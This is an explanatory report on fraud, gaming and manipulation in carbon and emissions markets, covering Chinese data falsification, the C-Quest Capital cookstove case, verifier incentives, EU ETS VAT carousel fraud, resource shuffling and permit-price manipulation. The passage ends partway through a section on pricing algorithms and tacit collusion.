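These findings came from the ministry's own inspections rather than from trials. They show that falsification involved every kind of company in the chain, but the cases were too few and too far from a random sample to show how much of the market's data was false.

The consultancy makes fraud easier. A power-station manager may not know which figure in the formula is worth falsifying or what a convincing laboratory report looks like, but a consultancy can learn this once and use it for every client.

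#### Lower rewards and higher fines

In 2022 the ministry cut the default to 30.85, which reduced the shortfall in the example by more than a third. The lower default makes a false test less valuable, but it also gives honest firms less reason to test. The ministry also began requiring firms to upload key data every month, which makes it harder to backdate a year's worth of tests, whatever the default is.

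Under the ministry's original rules, a firm that filed a false report faced a fine of only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. The authorities could also deduct the tonnes it had hidden from its next allocation, but that just took back what the firm should have surrendered anyway.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a stronger regulation that took effect on 1 May 2024. A firm that falsifies its data now loses its illegal gains and pays a fine of five to ten times that amount. If the gains are below 500,000 yuan, the fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan. Regulators can also fine the managers responsible, and can cut a firm's next allocation by half or more if it refuses to correct its report. Laboratories and consultancies also face fines based on their gains, and can lose the right to do this work. A company that prepares emissions reports can no longer review reports in the same province.

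To see how much difference this makes, suppose the invented power station saves 12.3 million yuan if nobody catches it. If the authorities do catch it, it loses the saving and pays the fine. Fraud stops being profitable when the chance of getting caught exceeds these levels:

| Fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 30,000 yuan (original maximum) | 99.8% |
| Five times the gain | 17% |
| Ten times the gain | 9% |
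| 2 million yuan | 86% |

The last row applies if officials decide that money saved by not buying allowances isn't an "illegal gain". A power station that under-reports its emissions usually saves money without receiving any, so the result depends heavily on how officials interpret the term. The calculation leaves out personal fines and criminal charges, which may worry a manager more than anything the company pays. In 2023 China's highest court and top prosecutors stated that staff of companies hired to test, report or verify emissions could commit a crime by producing false documents.

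Enforcement since then is difficult to judge from published cases, because a small number could mean either that firms now report honestly or that inspectors no longer find what firms hide. Inspectors also have to understand several more production processes, because the government extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025.

### Cookstove surveys at CQC

CQC Impact Investors, also known as C-Quest Capital, was one of the world's largest developers of cookstove projects. On 2 October 2024, US authorities announced criminal and civil cases over its credits. The company and one executive have admitted some of the facts, but the accusations against two other executives remain unproven.

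#### What the company and its chief operating officer admitted

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets and can pursue fraud in the underlying commodities, issued an order against the company. According to the CFTC (2024), the company admitted that it reported false information to at least one registry and to outside reviewers between about 2019 and December 2023. It received millions more credits than it was entitled to. The order covers projects that distributed LED light bulbs as well as stoves. The CFTC attributes the conduct to some of the company's former executives, supervisors, and operations and compliance staff.

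Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, admitted to the CFTC that he had taken part intentionally. He also pleaded guilty to three criminal charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, commodities fraud and securities fraud.

The company paid a $1 million penalty and agreed to cancel or retire enough credits to make up for the false ones. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, puts the number at 6 million. This was probably more expensive than the penalty, since 6 million credits would cost $12 million even at $2 each. Separately, Verra cancelled five million over-issued credits after its own investigation (Keating, *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*). The two figures may include many of the same credits.

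#### What prosecutors allege

The criminal charges are against Kenneth Newcombe, the company's founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who led its carbon accounting team. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that in August 2021 surveys for two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia showed only about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Newcombe called this "a disaster for us". Goswami later wrote that the only option left was to "revise" the results. The executives then allegedly agreed on new numbers and had someone outside the company fill in survey forms to match.

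The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024), a civil case against Newcombe, describes a similar episode from September 2022. Staff calculated a low result for a project, and Newcombe gave one of them a higher target for credits per household. The employee told him reaching it would mean altering the data. Staff altered the data and checked with Newcombe that the new result was good enough, and the registry issued the credits. The complaint alleges that in November 2023 Newcombe signed a statement that the project's information was true. It also says he sat on the registry's board throughout.

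Both cases describe a subtler method, which doesn't require a false entry when the surveyor fills in the form. When surveyors found a missing or broken stove in their sample, staff allegedly rebuilt or repaired it and reported it as working. The CFTC says staff reported such stoves as having worked for the whole period.

Sampling makes this very profitable. Suppose a developer has installed 100,000 stoves and surveys 200 of them. If 120 work, the developer can claim credits for 60,000 stoves. If it repairs 60 of the broken stoves in the sample, it can claim credits for 90,000. Each repair adds 500 stoves to the claim, though only one has been fixed. These repairs would be good maintenance if the developer made them across the whole project, but when it repairs only the sampled stoves, the sample no longer shows how many of the others work.

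Prosecutors trace the problem to rapid growth. They allege that from around 2020 the company's targets led it to use partners who installed stoves badly, put them in the wrong places or claimed stoves they had never installed. An honest survey would have exposed this. The inflated credit figures also allegedly helped persuade an investor to commit up to $250 million, including more than $16 million for some of Newcombe's shares. If so, the people at the top gained more from the false data than the value of the credits.

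#### How it came to light, and where the cases stand

The company reported the misconduct itself. Prosecutors said that neither the public nor the Justice Department had known about it, and they declined to charge the company partly for this reason. According to the CFTC's complaint, others at the company had learned of the fraud and raised it with Newcombe, who tried to minimise his role. So colleagues appear to have exposed the fraud, after verifiers had handled the company's reports for about four years.

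That doesn't prove the verifiers were corrupt or even careless. The authorities say the company deceived them too. A verifier who receives a complete set of survey forms and visits a household where the stove now works may have no reason to object.

A spokesperson for Newcombe denied the charges, according to OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*. In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). The Climate Litigation Database entry for *United States v. Newcombe* lists no conviction, acquittal or dismissal, but it also lists no events after October 2024, so it is weak evidence that the case is still open. Newcombe and Goswami are presumed innocent unless convicted.

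### Why verifiers pass their clients

In the EU ETS and most crediting systems, the firm chooses and pays its verifier. The firm wants approval and gains nothing from a particularly thorough check, so it has reason to choose a verifier that is cheap and easy to satisfy.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of €5,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years if it approves this year's report. Refusing would cost it €25,000. If a false approval has a 2% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty exceeds the lost profit only if the penalty is above €1.25 million. With a 20% chance, the penalty only has to be above €125,000.

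Verification can fail without bribery when firms pay their own verifiers. If strict verifiers lose a few clients each year to lenient ones, the lenient ones will end up with most of the market, even if every verifier believes in its own standards. Price competition makes the problem worse, because a careful site visit takes days and a verifier that skips it can charge less for a certificate that looks the same.

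Accreditation is meant to counter this, since a verifier that loses it loses all its clients at once. The UN suspended some of the CDM's biggest verifiers over failings in their work: DNV in 2008, SGS in 2009 and TÜV SÜD in 2010. All three got their accreditation back. A regulator that depends on a handful of large verifiers can't easily keep them out for long.

China's experience suggests that changing who pays the verifiers isn't a sufficient remedy. Provincial authorities there organised verification and could hire verifiers at public expense, yet the ministry still found two verification companies that had approved reports without checking them properly. A verifier working for the government no longer has to please the firm, but it can still save money by doing little work if nobody checks the result.

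### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment on local air and water pollution, not carbon, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different arrangement over two years:

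- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory couldn't withhold it.
- Independent technicians went back to a random share of the factories, about 20%, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution there too. This gave them a true figure to compare with the auditors' reports.

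Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as the HFC-23 factories' waste rates clustered at the cap. An auditor inventing a number has no reason to go lower than necessary, and a figure close to the limit may look more believable.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them. So the improvement can't be due only to choosing more honest auditors.

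The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement, and most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted the most. The result is important because a regulator could have filed the honest reports and done nothing. In Gujarat the worst polluters risked heavy penalties, including closure, once the regulator could identify them.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, and there is no basis for expecting the full effect from central payment alone. It also took place in a single state, Gujarat, where auditing was unusually poor to begin with. European verifiers may already do better than Gujarat's auditors did, in which case the same changes would improve their work less.

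How far this lesson applies to carbon markets depends on whether a second person can repeat the measurement. An inspector can retest a retained coal sample or make an unannounced visit to a household with a cookstove. Meters that record emissions in the chimney leave fewer chances to tamper with samples, though someone still has to check the meters. A back-check of a forest baseline can confirm only the maps and the arithmetic.

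Even stoves are hard to recheck in a war zone. Critics of the UN-approved cookstove project in Myanmar say remote audits can't establish whether its emission cuts are real, according to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026). Verra has paused projects in Myanmar over political risks and sanctions, and the UN is due to review the concerns in February 2027. Assigning auditors at random would do little to help in Myanmar if none of them could safely reach the households.

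### A buyer that advises the regulator

Conflicts of interest can also arise before there is anything to verify. The EU is setting up a certification system for carbon removal credits, which are earned by taking CO2 out of the air and storing it. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced the first signed and planned purchases by a group of corporate buyers, worth more than €120 million across 13 projects (*Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million*, 2026).

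Two days later, Euronews' *Deloitte's dual role raises conflict-of-interest concerns in EU carbon market* (2026) reported that the consultancy Deloitte was buying EU-certified removals while advising the Commission on how businesses could use them. A watchdog questioned the arrangement.

A company that owns removal credits gains if the rules let businesses use them for more purposes, because the credits probably become more valuable. Deloitte may also know things about buyers' needs that the Commission wants to hear. The report contains no evidence that Deloitte gave biased advice or broke a rule, and Deloitte isn't accused of verifying its own purchases. Back-checks would help little in a dispute like this, because there is no true value to compare advice on how to write a rule with. The Commission could instead publish the advice and its advisers' holdings, or take the advice from someone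 who doesn't own the credits.

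## Exploits between two sets of rules: tax fraud, reused credits and relabelled electricity

In the largest known fraud in the EU ETS, criminal groups bought allowances in one country without tax, sold them in another with tax added, and disappeared with the tax. The allowances were genuine, and the groups didn't need to falsify emissions data or own a factory.

They could do this because allowances came under two sets of rules, one for carbon trading and one for sales tax. Each made sense by itself. Goods cross borders inside the EU untaxed so that the buyer's country can collect the tax. The carbon market let almost anyone open an account in order to attract plenty of buyers and sellers. Together, these rules let a stranger with a letterbox company collect tax on millions of euros of sales in an afternoon.

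Firms and governments have profited legally from similar gaps. If a credit or a megawatt-hour counts for more under one set of rules than under another, someone can gain by moving it across, even when emissions stay the same.

### How to steal tax with an allowance

A business in the EU adds value-added tax (VAT) to its sales, deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and pays the difference to the tax authority. If it sells to a business in another EU country, it charges no VAT but can still reclaim what it paid.

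Take 100,000 allowances at €12.50 each, roughly the price in May 2009, and the French VAT rate of 19.6%. The three companies are invented:

| Step | Price without VAT | What happens to the VAT |
|---|---|---|
| A, in France, buys the allowances from abroad | €1,250,000 | None is due to the seller |
| A sells them to B, also in France | €1,230,000 | A collects €241,080 and keeps it |
| B sells them to C, also in France | €1,240,000 | B collects €243,040, deducts €241,080 and pays €1,960 |
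| C sells them abroad | €1,250,000 | C charges none and reclaims €243,040 |

Company A loses €20,000 on the allowances but keeps €241,080 in tax, so it is €221,080 ahead when it vanishes. B and C make €10,000 each. The French state receives €1,960 and refunds €243,040, so it loses the €241,080 that A kept.

The foreign buyer can then sell the same allowances to a new company like A, which is why people call this carousel fraud. After twenty rounds the state has lost €4.8 million on allowances worth €1.25 million. Criminals had long run the same scheme with mobile phones, but it was faster with allowances because traders could buy and sell them in seconds, while phones have to be shipped.

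### How much was stolen, and by whom

Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) put the tax losses at about €5 billion over 18 months and estimated that fraud made up as much as 90% of trading volume in some countries. At €12.50 an allowance and a VAT rate of about 20%, each sale yields €2.50 in stolen tax, so stealing €5 billion would take 2 billion sales, about as many as the allowances EU governments handed out in a year. This is a rough check because prices varied considerably over the period, but it suggests that many allowances were resold repeatedly as part of the fraud.

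Other estimates are lower. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the French loss alone at €1.6 billion in its *Synthèses du Rapport public annuel* (2012). *Statistical evidence of tax fraud on the carbon allowances market*, an academic paper based on market data, estimated the fraud at €1.3 billion. If the French auditors are right, the paper's figure must be too low for Europe as a whole.

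The main actors were organised criminals. According to the Cour des comptes, they used shell companies with token capital, a letterbox address and front managers who concealed the real organisers. They sent the proceeds straight to countries that were unlikely to help investigators.

Established firms provided the market these companies needed. BlueNext, the Paris carbon exchange, and the state-owned bank that kept the French registry both reported suspicious trades to the anti-money-laundering authorities early on. The bank began doing so in November 2008. Yet BlueNext didn't suspend any members before the fraud ended in June 2009. The government was slow too. In February 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering unit sent ministers a secret note about the suspected fraud, but the official in charge of tax inspections never saw it. The Cour des comptes estimates that the authorities wasted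 two or three months, which cost €600–800 million.

A bank could also profit from the fraud by asking no questions. Revue Banque, a French banking journal, describes a Belgian version in which the fraudsters offered a bank allowances below the market price to ensure a quick sale. The bank bought them, reclaimed the VAT and resold them on BlueNext. A steady supply of cheap allowances from unknown companies should have worried a buyer, but trading desks also hope to find such bargains.

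In June 2016 a Frankfurt court convicted six former Deutsche Bank employees over their part in a fraud by an international gang, according to DW's *Six Deutsche Bank ex-staff convicted of fraud* (2016). The most senior, a division head, received three years in prison. The court found that he had suppressed growing suspicions about the bank's trading partners and was responsible for €145 million in lost tax. The other five received suspended sentences and fines. DW reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice later upheld most of the verdicts but lifted one suspended sentence because there was no proof that the employee had deliberately supported the fraud. Deutsche Bank said it had repaid the tax, and the authorities had not held the bank itself accountable.

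In May 2025 the UK Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by Tradition Financial Services, an established broker that had arranged trades for five companies involved in the fraud. According to Exchange Chambers' *Bilta (UK) Ltd v Tradition Financial Services Ltd [2025] UKSC 18* (2025), the court held that outsiders who dishonestly assist a fraudulent business can be liable along with the people who run it.

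### Making the buyer account for the tax

The simple fix was a "reverse charge", under which the buyer accounts for the VAT instead of the seller. In the example, B would pay A only €1,230,000, then declare that it owes €241,080 in VAT and deduct the same amount on the same form. A never receives the tax, so it can't steal it, and nobody has to identify the criminal companies beforehand.

France instead exempted allowances from VAT on 11 June 2009, which ended the fraud there. The Netherlands, the UK and Spain also changed their tax rules that year. Europol reported that trading volume in the four countries then fell by up to 90%. A change in tax rules gives honest traders who can reclaim VAT little reason to stop trading, so the drop supports the claim that most of the volume was fraudulent.

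But each country had to close its own gap, and even in 2010 an EU directive allowed but did not require the reverse charge for allowances. In the German case, according to The Local, the illegal trading ran from September 2009 to April 2010, after France had closed its gap. In Belgium the fraud stopped once the reverse charge took effect in January 2010. Late that year Italy's power exchange halted carbon trading, and police then raided about 150 companies, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits*. The criminals seem to have moved from country to country, though some authorities may just have noticed the fraud later than others.

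### Used credits and stolen allowances

In March 2010 traders on BlueNext discovered that some of the credits on sale had already been used. Hungarian firms had surrendered them to cover emissions under the EU ETS, and the Hungarian government had then sold around 2 million of them. The Kyoto Protocol allowed this. Hungary's emissions were so far below its Kyoto target that it could meet the target without the credits.

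European firms couldn't use the credits again, because the EU ETS accepted each one only once. Hungary had meant them for buyers outside the EU, but they passed through several traders and came back to the EU. BlueNext suspended trading in this type of credit, and the EU changed its registry rules to stop such resales. The sale seems to have been legal under the treaty, but it let one claimed reduction cover two tonnes of emissions, one in Hungary and one wherever the next user was.

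Thieves also stole allowances directly from registry accounts. On 28 January 2010 account holders in several countries received fake emails asking for their registry passwords. Only seven of nearly 2,000 German users gave theirs away, according to the German registry authority, DEHSt, but that was enough for the thieves to get in. Thirteen European countries temporarily closed their registries. In November 2010 thieves took about 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim. After further thefts in January 2011, the European Commission suspended transfers throughout the system.

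Thieves also exploited differences in how member states' laws treat allowances. Someone who buys a stolen allowance in good faith may be able to keep it in one country but have to return it in another. A thief who moves allowances abroad within minutes therefore leaves the victim with a difficult claim.

### What the auditors found in 2015

The EU replaced the national registries with a single Union Registry in 2012 and tightened security. It also decided to bring most immediate sales of allowances under the rules for financial markets, which already covered allowance futures. The European Court of Auditors' *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* (2015) concluded that these changes had helped significantly but left serious gaps.

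Most of the gaps in oversight lay between authorities. The auditors found significant weaknesses in how national administrators decided who could open an account and how they monitored transactions. The Commission ran the registry that held all the accounts, but data-protection rules prevented it from monitoring transactions properly. No EU-level body supervised the carbon market. A national administrator could therefore see part of a carousel fraud that crossed several borders and not recognise it as fraud.

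The auditors also found a need for better oversight of private trades outside exchanges, smaller traders, and firms that traded mainly to comply with the EU ETS. They wanted a clearer legal definition of an allowance and asked the Commission to consider how to monitor cross-border transactions at EU level. The Commission accepted most of the recommendations addressed to it, according to the news service Carbon Pulse.

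Later evidence suggests that the risk persists, but it doesn't measure actual crime. *EU ETS* (2023), a study for the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), surveyed registry account holders between November 2020 and February 2021 and projected about 3,300 suspicious patterns of transactions from their answers. A suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation, and only about a third of the account holders contacted responded.

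### Credits from countries with emissions to spare

The Hungarian resale depended on a surplus in the country's Kyoto emissions budget. Several other countries, including Russia and Ukraine, also had surpluses. Firms in the EU ETS couldn't surrender the spare units from these budgets, but they could surrender JI credits. A government with a surplus could in effect convert its spare units into JI credits by approving a project, cancelling one spare unit for each credit and issuing the credits to the project's owners.

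The Kyoto Protocol made countries cancel a unit for every credit, and the EU ETS accepted credits from an established UN system. Both safeguards looked sound, but a country loses nothing by cancelling a unit it would never have needed.

By March 2015 countries had issued almost 872 million JI credits, a third of all Kyoto credits. Kollmuss and colleagues found that host countries had issued 97% of them without international oversight, under the same arrangement that the Russian waste-gas plants used. About three-quarters of all JI credits probably didn't represent additional reductions, and about 95% came from countries with a significant surplus. Multiplying these figures gives

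$$872 \times 0.75 \times 0.95 \approx 620 \text{ million tonnes}$$

The researchers estimate that JI may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes, compared with what they would have been if countries had met their targets at home. Firms had used more than 560 million of the credits in the EU ETS, which may have undermined its emissions target by about 400 million tonnes. Firms that surrendered credits could keep their own allowances for later, so the extra emissions could occur in later years.

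The three-quarters figure relies on judgement. The researchers read the documents for a random sample of 60 projects and asked whether each had plausibly needed the credits. They judged the claim of need not plausible for 73% of the credits and questionable for another 12%. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and use only public information.

Claims from the largest type of project can also be checked without judging the owners' motives. Heaps of coal waste in Ukraine can catch fire, and 78 projects earned credits for preventing this, mostly by removing the remaining coal. They received 26% of all JI credits. Their combined figures imply that they produced about 30% of Ukraine's coal, which is hard to believe. Almost all of them also registered in 2012, at least four years after work began, so they are unlikely to have been waiting for the credits.

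A surplus didn't always lead to bad credits. Poland also had one, but the researchers rated 70% of its credits as having high environmental integrity, along with 97% of Germany's. In both countries, many credits came from destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, which few owners would have paid to do without the credits. In most of Western Europe, these projects used strict baselines derived from European regulations. By contrast, the researchers had significant concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine.

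Verifiers could have caught some of the problems, but project owners chose and paid them, and the UN body that accredited them didn't monitor their work on projects that countries approved themselves. One company, Bureau Veritas, worked on projects that produced 78% of all JI credits. In the sample, 77% of the projects it assessed had implausible claims, compared with 12% of those assessed by others. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether owners with weak projects sought out an undemanding verifier or Bureau Veritas had more clients in the countries with the weakest projects.

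Most of this was gaming at worst, because host governments could largely write their own tests and the projects passed them. The EU has barred firms from using international credits in the EU ETS since 2021.

### Clean power here, dirty power there

A government that puts a price on carbon may also charge for the emissions from making imported goods, because production could otherwise move abroad. If the charge depends on the emissions of the plant that made the goods, exporters can send that country the output of their cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere. Economists call this resource shuffling.

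California faces this problem with electricity. It imports a large share of its power from neighbouring states, and its cap-and-trade scheme requires importers to surrender allowances for the emissions. Suppose a company outside California sells a million megawatt-hours a year from a coal station to California and the same amount from a hydroelectric dam to Oregon. The coal station emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The company then swaps the contracts:

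| | Power for California | Power for Oregon | Emissions California counts | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Coal | Hydro | 850,000 t | 850,000 t |
| After | Hydro | Coal | 0 | 850,000 t |

At $30 an allowance, the swap saves $25.5 million a year. Both stations run as before, and the flow of electricity may barely change because they feed the same western grid. Yet California's reported emissions fall by 850,000 tonnes without anyone filing a false number.

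A company can get part of the same benefit by hiding where the power came from. When an importer buys from a general pool and can't identify the power station, California assumes emissions of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about half the figure for coal. Coal power sold through the pool is therefore counted at about half its true emissions. This gives owners of coal stations a reason to stay anonymous, whereas China's high default for untested coal gave firms a reason to test.

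California's regulation bans resource shuffling, which it defines as a "plan, scheme, or artifice" to cut a firm's obligation by substituting cleaner deliveries for dirtier ones. The ban is hard to enforce because utilities change suppliers all the time because of price, drought and expiring contracts. To prove shuffling, the regulator has to know what a company would have bought without the carbon price. This can't be observed, and crediting has the same problem with its baselines. After power companies and a federal energy regulator raised concerns that the ban could disrupt the electricity supply, California listed transactions that don't count as shuffling, including some ways of getting out of coal contracts.

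Some cases are hard to classify. At the end of 2013, the cap's first year, the utility Southern California Edison sold its share of two units at the Four Corners coal station in New Mexico to an Arizona utility. The units kept running, so most of the emissions California appeared to cut through the sale had moved to Arizona's customers. But a 2006 Californian law already discouraged utilities from investing in such plants, and the buyer closed three older units at the same site. The sale had at least some of the effect of shuffling, but that may not have been the motive.

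Shuffling can happen without anyone planning it. Since 2014 a shared market has balanced electricity supply and demand across several western states every few minutes. Its software selects the cheapest combination of power stations, and power assigned to California costs more if it needs allowances. The software therefore tended to assign hydroelectric power to California, while coal and gas stations replaced it elsewhere. California's regulators began retiring extra allowances to cover the emissions they had missed, and the market operator limited how much power the software could assign in this way.

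### The EU's border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism has created the same incentive for heavy industry since the start of 2026. Importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium must buy certificates for the emissions from producing those goods. The emissions are calculated from either verified figures for the plant or default values.

Suppose a foreign steelmaker has two mills that each make a million tonnes a year. One melts scrap and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, while the other uses a blast furnace and emits 2 tonnes. If the company has been sending half of each mill's output to the EU, those exports account for 1.2 million tonnes of CO2. If it sends the scrap mill's entire output instead, they account for 0.4 million. At €65 a certificate, the importers save €52 million a year, although both mills produce and emit as much as before. That is the saving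 under the full charge, but until 2034 importers get a deduction that mirrors the free allowances of EU producers, which changes the amount saved.

There is plenty of clean steel to shuffle. Electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, make more than a quarter of the world's steel, many times what the EU imports. Transport costs limit this shuffling, and so does product quality, since scrap-based steel doesn't suit every use. But a company needs only enough clean steel to cover its European orders.

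The EU's circumvention rules cover changes in trade that have no sufficient economic justification other than avoiding the charge, but an exporter can usually give another reason for sending a particular product to a particular customer. The EU also sets its default values deliberately high, which discourages exporters from hiding dirty production behind an average. This does not prevent shuffling, because the scrap mill's owner is happy to report its real emissions.

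Charging all steel from a country at that country's average emissions would remove the gain from shuffling. If the two mills in the example were the country's entire industry, every tonne of steel would count as 1.2 tonnes of CO2, whichever mill made it. But the owner of the blast furnace would then save little by cleaning it up, because the benefit would be spread across every exporter in the country. Plant-level figures give the owner more reason to cut emissions, and they would leave no gain from shuffling if the countries buying the dirty steel put a similar price on carbon.

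## Price manipulation by permit holders and by trading algorithms

A firm that operates in two linked markets can gain by overpaying in one. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001, some power companies paid more than other buyers for pollution permits. The expensive permits may have helped them justify higher prices for electricity, which they sold in far larger amounts. More recently, experiments have found that pricing software can also keep prices high without any agreement between its owners.

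### How a permit holder gains by moving the price

In 1984 the economist Robert Hahn worked out what a firm would do if it were large enough to move the permit price. A firm with permits to sell would hold some back to raise the price, and a firm that needed permits would buy fewer to lower it. A government could remove both incentives by giving the firm exactly as many permits as it would use.

Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, showed that this remedy fails once the product market is taken into account. A power company passes permit costs on to its customers, so it can gain from a higher permit price even if it has to buy permits. For each €1 rise in the permit price, the company's gain is roughly

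$$\theta Q - (H - A)$$

where $\theta$ is the resulting rise in the electricity price per megawatt-hour, $Q$ is the electricity it sells, $H$ is the number of permits it holds and $A$ is the number it got free.

The German company RWE generated 656 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2005–2007. It received 414 million free permits and bought about 40 million more. If the price of electricity rose by €0.40 per megawatt-hour for each €1 increase in the permit price, the lowest value Hintermann considered, each €1 increase cost RWE about €40 million in permits and brought in about €262 million from electricity. The calculation is rough because it assumes that RWE's output stayed the same and that it sold all its electricity at the market price.

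This gain is only a windfall unless the firm does something to raise the price, such as buying permits it doesn't need.

### Los Angeles, 2000–2001

RECLAIM, a permit market for the Los Angeles area, started in 1994 with 390 participants. It covers nitrogen oxides (NOx), which cause smog, rather than carbon dioxide. Each credit allows one pound of emissions in a particular year. Firms had more credits than they needed until 1999, but the supply shrank every year. The average price of a credit for use in 2000 rose from $2.25 in 1999 to $21.11 in 2000.

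California usually had a single wholesale electricity price for the whole state, so a power station in Los Angeles could set the price for stations that needed no credits. Suppose a company sells 50 megawatt-hours an hour from an old Los Angeles station, which emits 2 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, and 950 from stations elsewhere that need no credits. If credits rise from $2 to $20 a pound, the old station's costs rise by $36 per megawatt-hour. If the company raises the station's bid by that amount and the bid sets the state price, it pays $1,800 an hour more for credits and earns $36,000 an hour more from electricity.

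This works only if no rival can offer cheaper power. In 2000 California's electricity imports fell to about half their earlier level, and the remaining suppliers could often set the price. They could have bid high without any credits, but a high bid is easier to defend to regulators and the public if the supplier can show that it paid a lot for credits.

Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, looked for evidence of this in three ways. They first compared what different buyers paid in 1,792 trades. Suppliers with power stations both inside and outside the Los Angeles district paid 21–27% more than other participants for 2000 credits and 25–30% more for 2001 credits. These suppliers paid no more than others for credits from earlier years, which were too plentiful to justify a high electricity bid.

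This is the strongest part of the study, but the group had only two companies, Dynegy and Reliant. The comparison also adjusts for the year of each trade but not the month, and prices rose steeply during 2000. A company that bought late that year, or in a hurry, would have paid more without wanting to.

Kolstad and Wolak then compared the output of 92 power units with a simulation of a competitive market. Expensive credits should have made the Los Angeles units run less. But relative to the simulation, the two companies' units there increased their output by about 67 megawatt-hours an hour from 1998, compared with other owners' units. Kolstad and Wolak suggest that companies held back cheaper units so that expensive ones would set the price. But the same companies' units outside the district, which needed no credits, showed an increase of 47 megawatt-hours an hour on the same measure, so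 most of the pattern has some other cause. Some Los Angeles units may also have had to run to keep the local grid stable, which the study didn't account for.

Finally, Kolstad and Wolak estimated the costs implied by each company's bids. An extra dollar of fuel cost raised the implied cost by about a dollar, but an extra dollar of credit cost raised it by significantly less, as if the companies didn't treat credits as a full cost. However, the researchers had daily prices for gas but only monthly averages for credits, whose prices varied widely from trade to trade. That imprecision would lower the estimated effect of credit costs even if the companies counted them in full.

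Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive", which seems right. The premium suggests that two companies weren't trying very hard to buy cheaply, but the study doesn't show how much this added to electricity bills. Earlier research found that suppliers charged far above competitive levels in 2000 even after counting the full cost of credits, so expensive credits can't explain the whole crisis.

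RECLAIM's trading rules made the strategy cheap. Each buyer negotiated its own price, so a company that wanted a receipt showing a high price could buy just a few credits at that price. The average trade shrank from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, although scarcity could also have caused the decline.

### Spare allowances in the EU ETS

Hintermann tested whether Europe's ten largest power companies had pushed up the allowance price in 2005–2007. All ten gained from a high price, even though most had to buy allowances. He looked for companies that at some point held more allowances than they would need for all three years. Spare allowances expired at the end of the period, so companies could not have been saving them for later.

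Six companies met this test: RWE, E.ON, Vattenfall, EdF, Suez and EnBW. Hintermann then checked two innocent explanations. A company that expected prices to rise might have bought allowances early to sell at the end, but RWE, E.ON and EdF received more allowances than they transferred out in the closing months. The other three sold only some of their surplus.

A cautious company might also have bought extra permits in case its emissions turned out higher than expected. Hintermann had enough data to forecast emissions for four companies. Such caution could explain E.ON's and EdF's holdings, but RWE and Vattenfall held more permits than they would have needed even if their emissions had reached the top of the forecast range, which they had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

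Hintermann concludes that manipulation is a likely explanation for RWE and Vattenfall and a possible one for the other four. But the surpluses were small. RWE ended the period with 11 million spare allowances, or 2.5% of its emissions, and Vattenfall with 3.4 million, or 1.3%. Errors of that size seem plausible in a new market, even for sophisticated companies.

It is also unclear whether purchases on this scale could move the price. The ten companies produced 29% of the emissions in the scheme, and by the usual measure the market was far less concentrated than the level that worries competition authorities. But by April 2006 only about half of all allowances belonged to installations that had ever traded, so a large, steady buyer had more influence than its share of emissions suggests. Hintermann didn't estimate the effect on the price, and he thinks manipulation was much less likely once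 more firms were trading.

He also cites two studies of the American sulphur market that found no manipulation, but they didn't consider the link to electricity prices.

### How software can keep prices high without an agreement

In these cases, one firm moves the price by itself. Several firms can also keep prices high without communicating, if each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion.

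Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day when they compete and $12 when both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 for one day, after which both go back to $10 for good. Let $\delta$ be the value a seller puts today on a dollar earned tomorrow. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$\delta \ge \frac{15 - 12}{15 - 10} = 0.6$$

If the rival notices a cut only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.75. Sellers can therefore sustain high prices more easily when they are patient and can see what their rivals charge.

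Simple learning programs can arrive at such behaviour by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price $p$ in each situation $s$, where the situation is the prices both sellers charged last time. After earning a profit $\pi$, it updates the entry it used:

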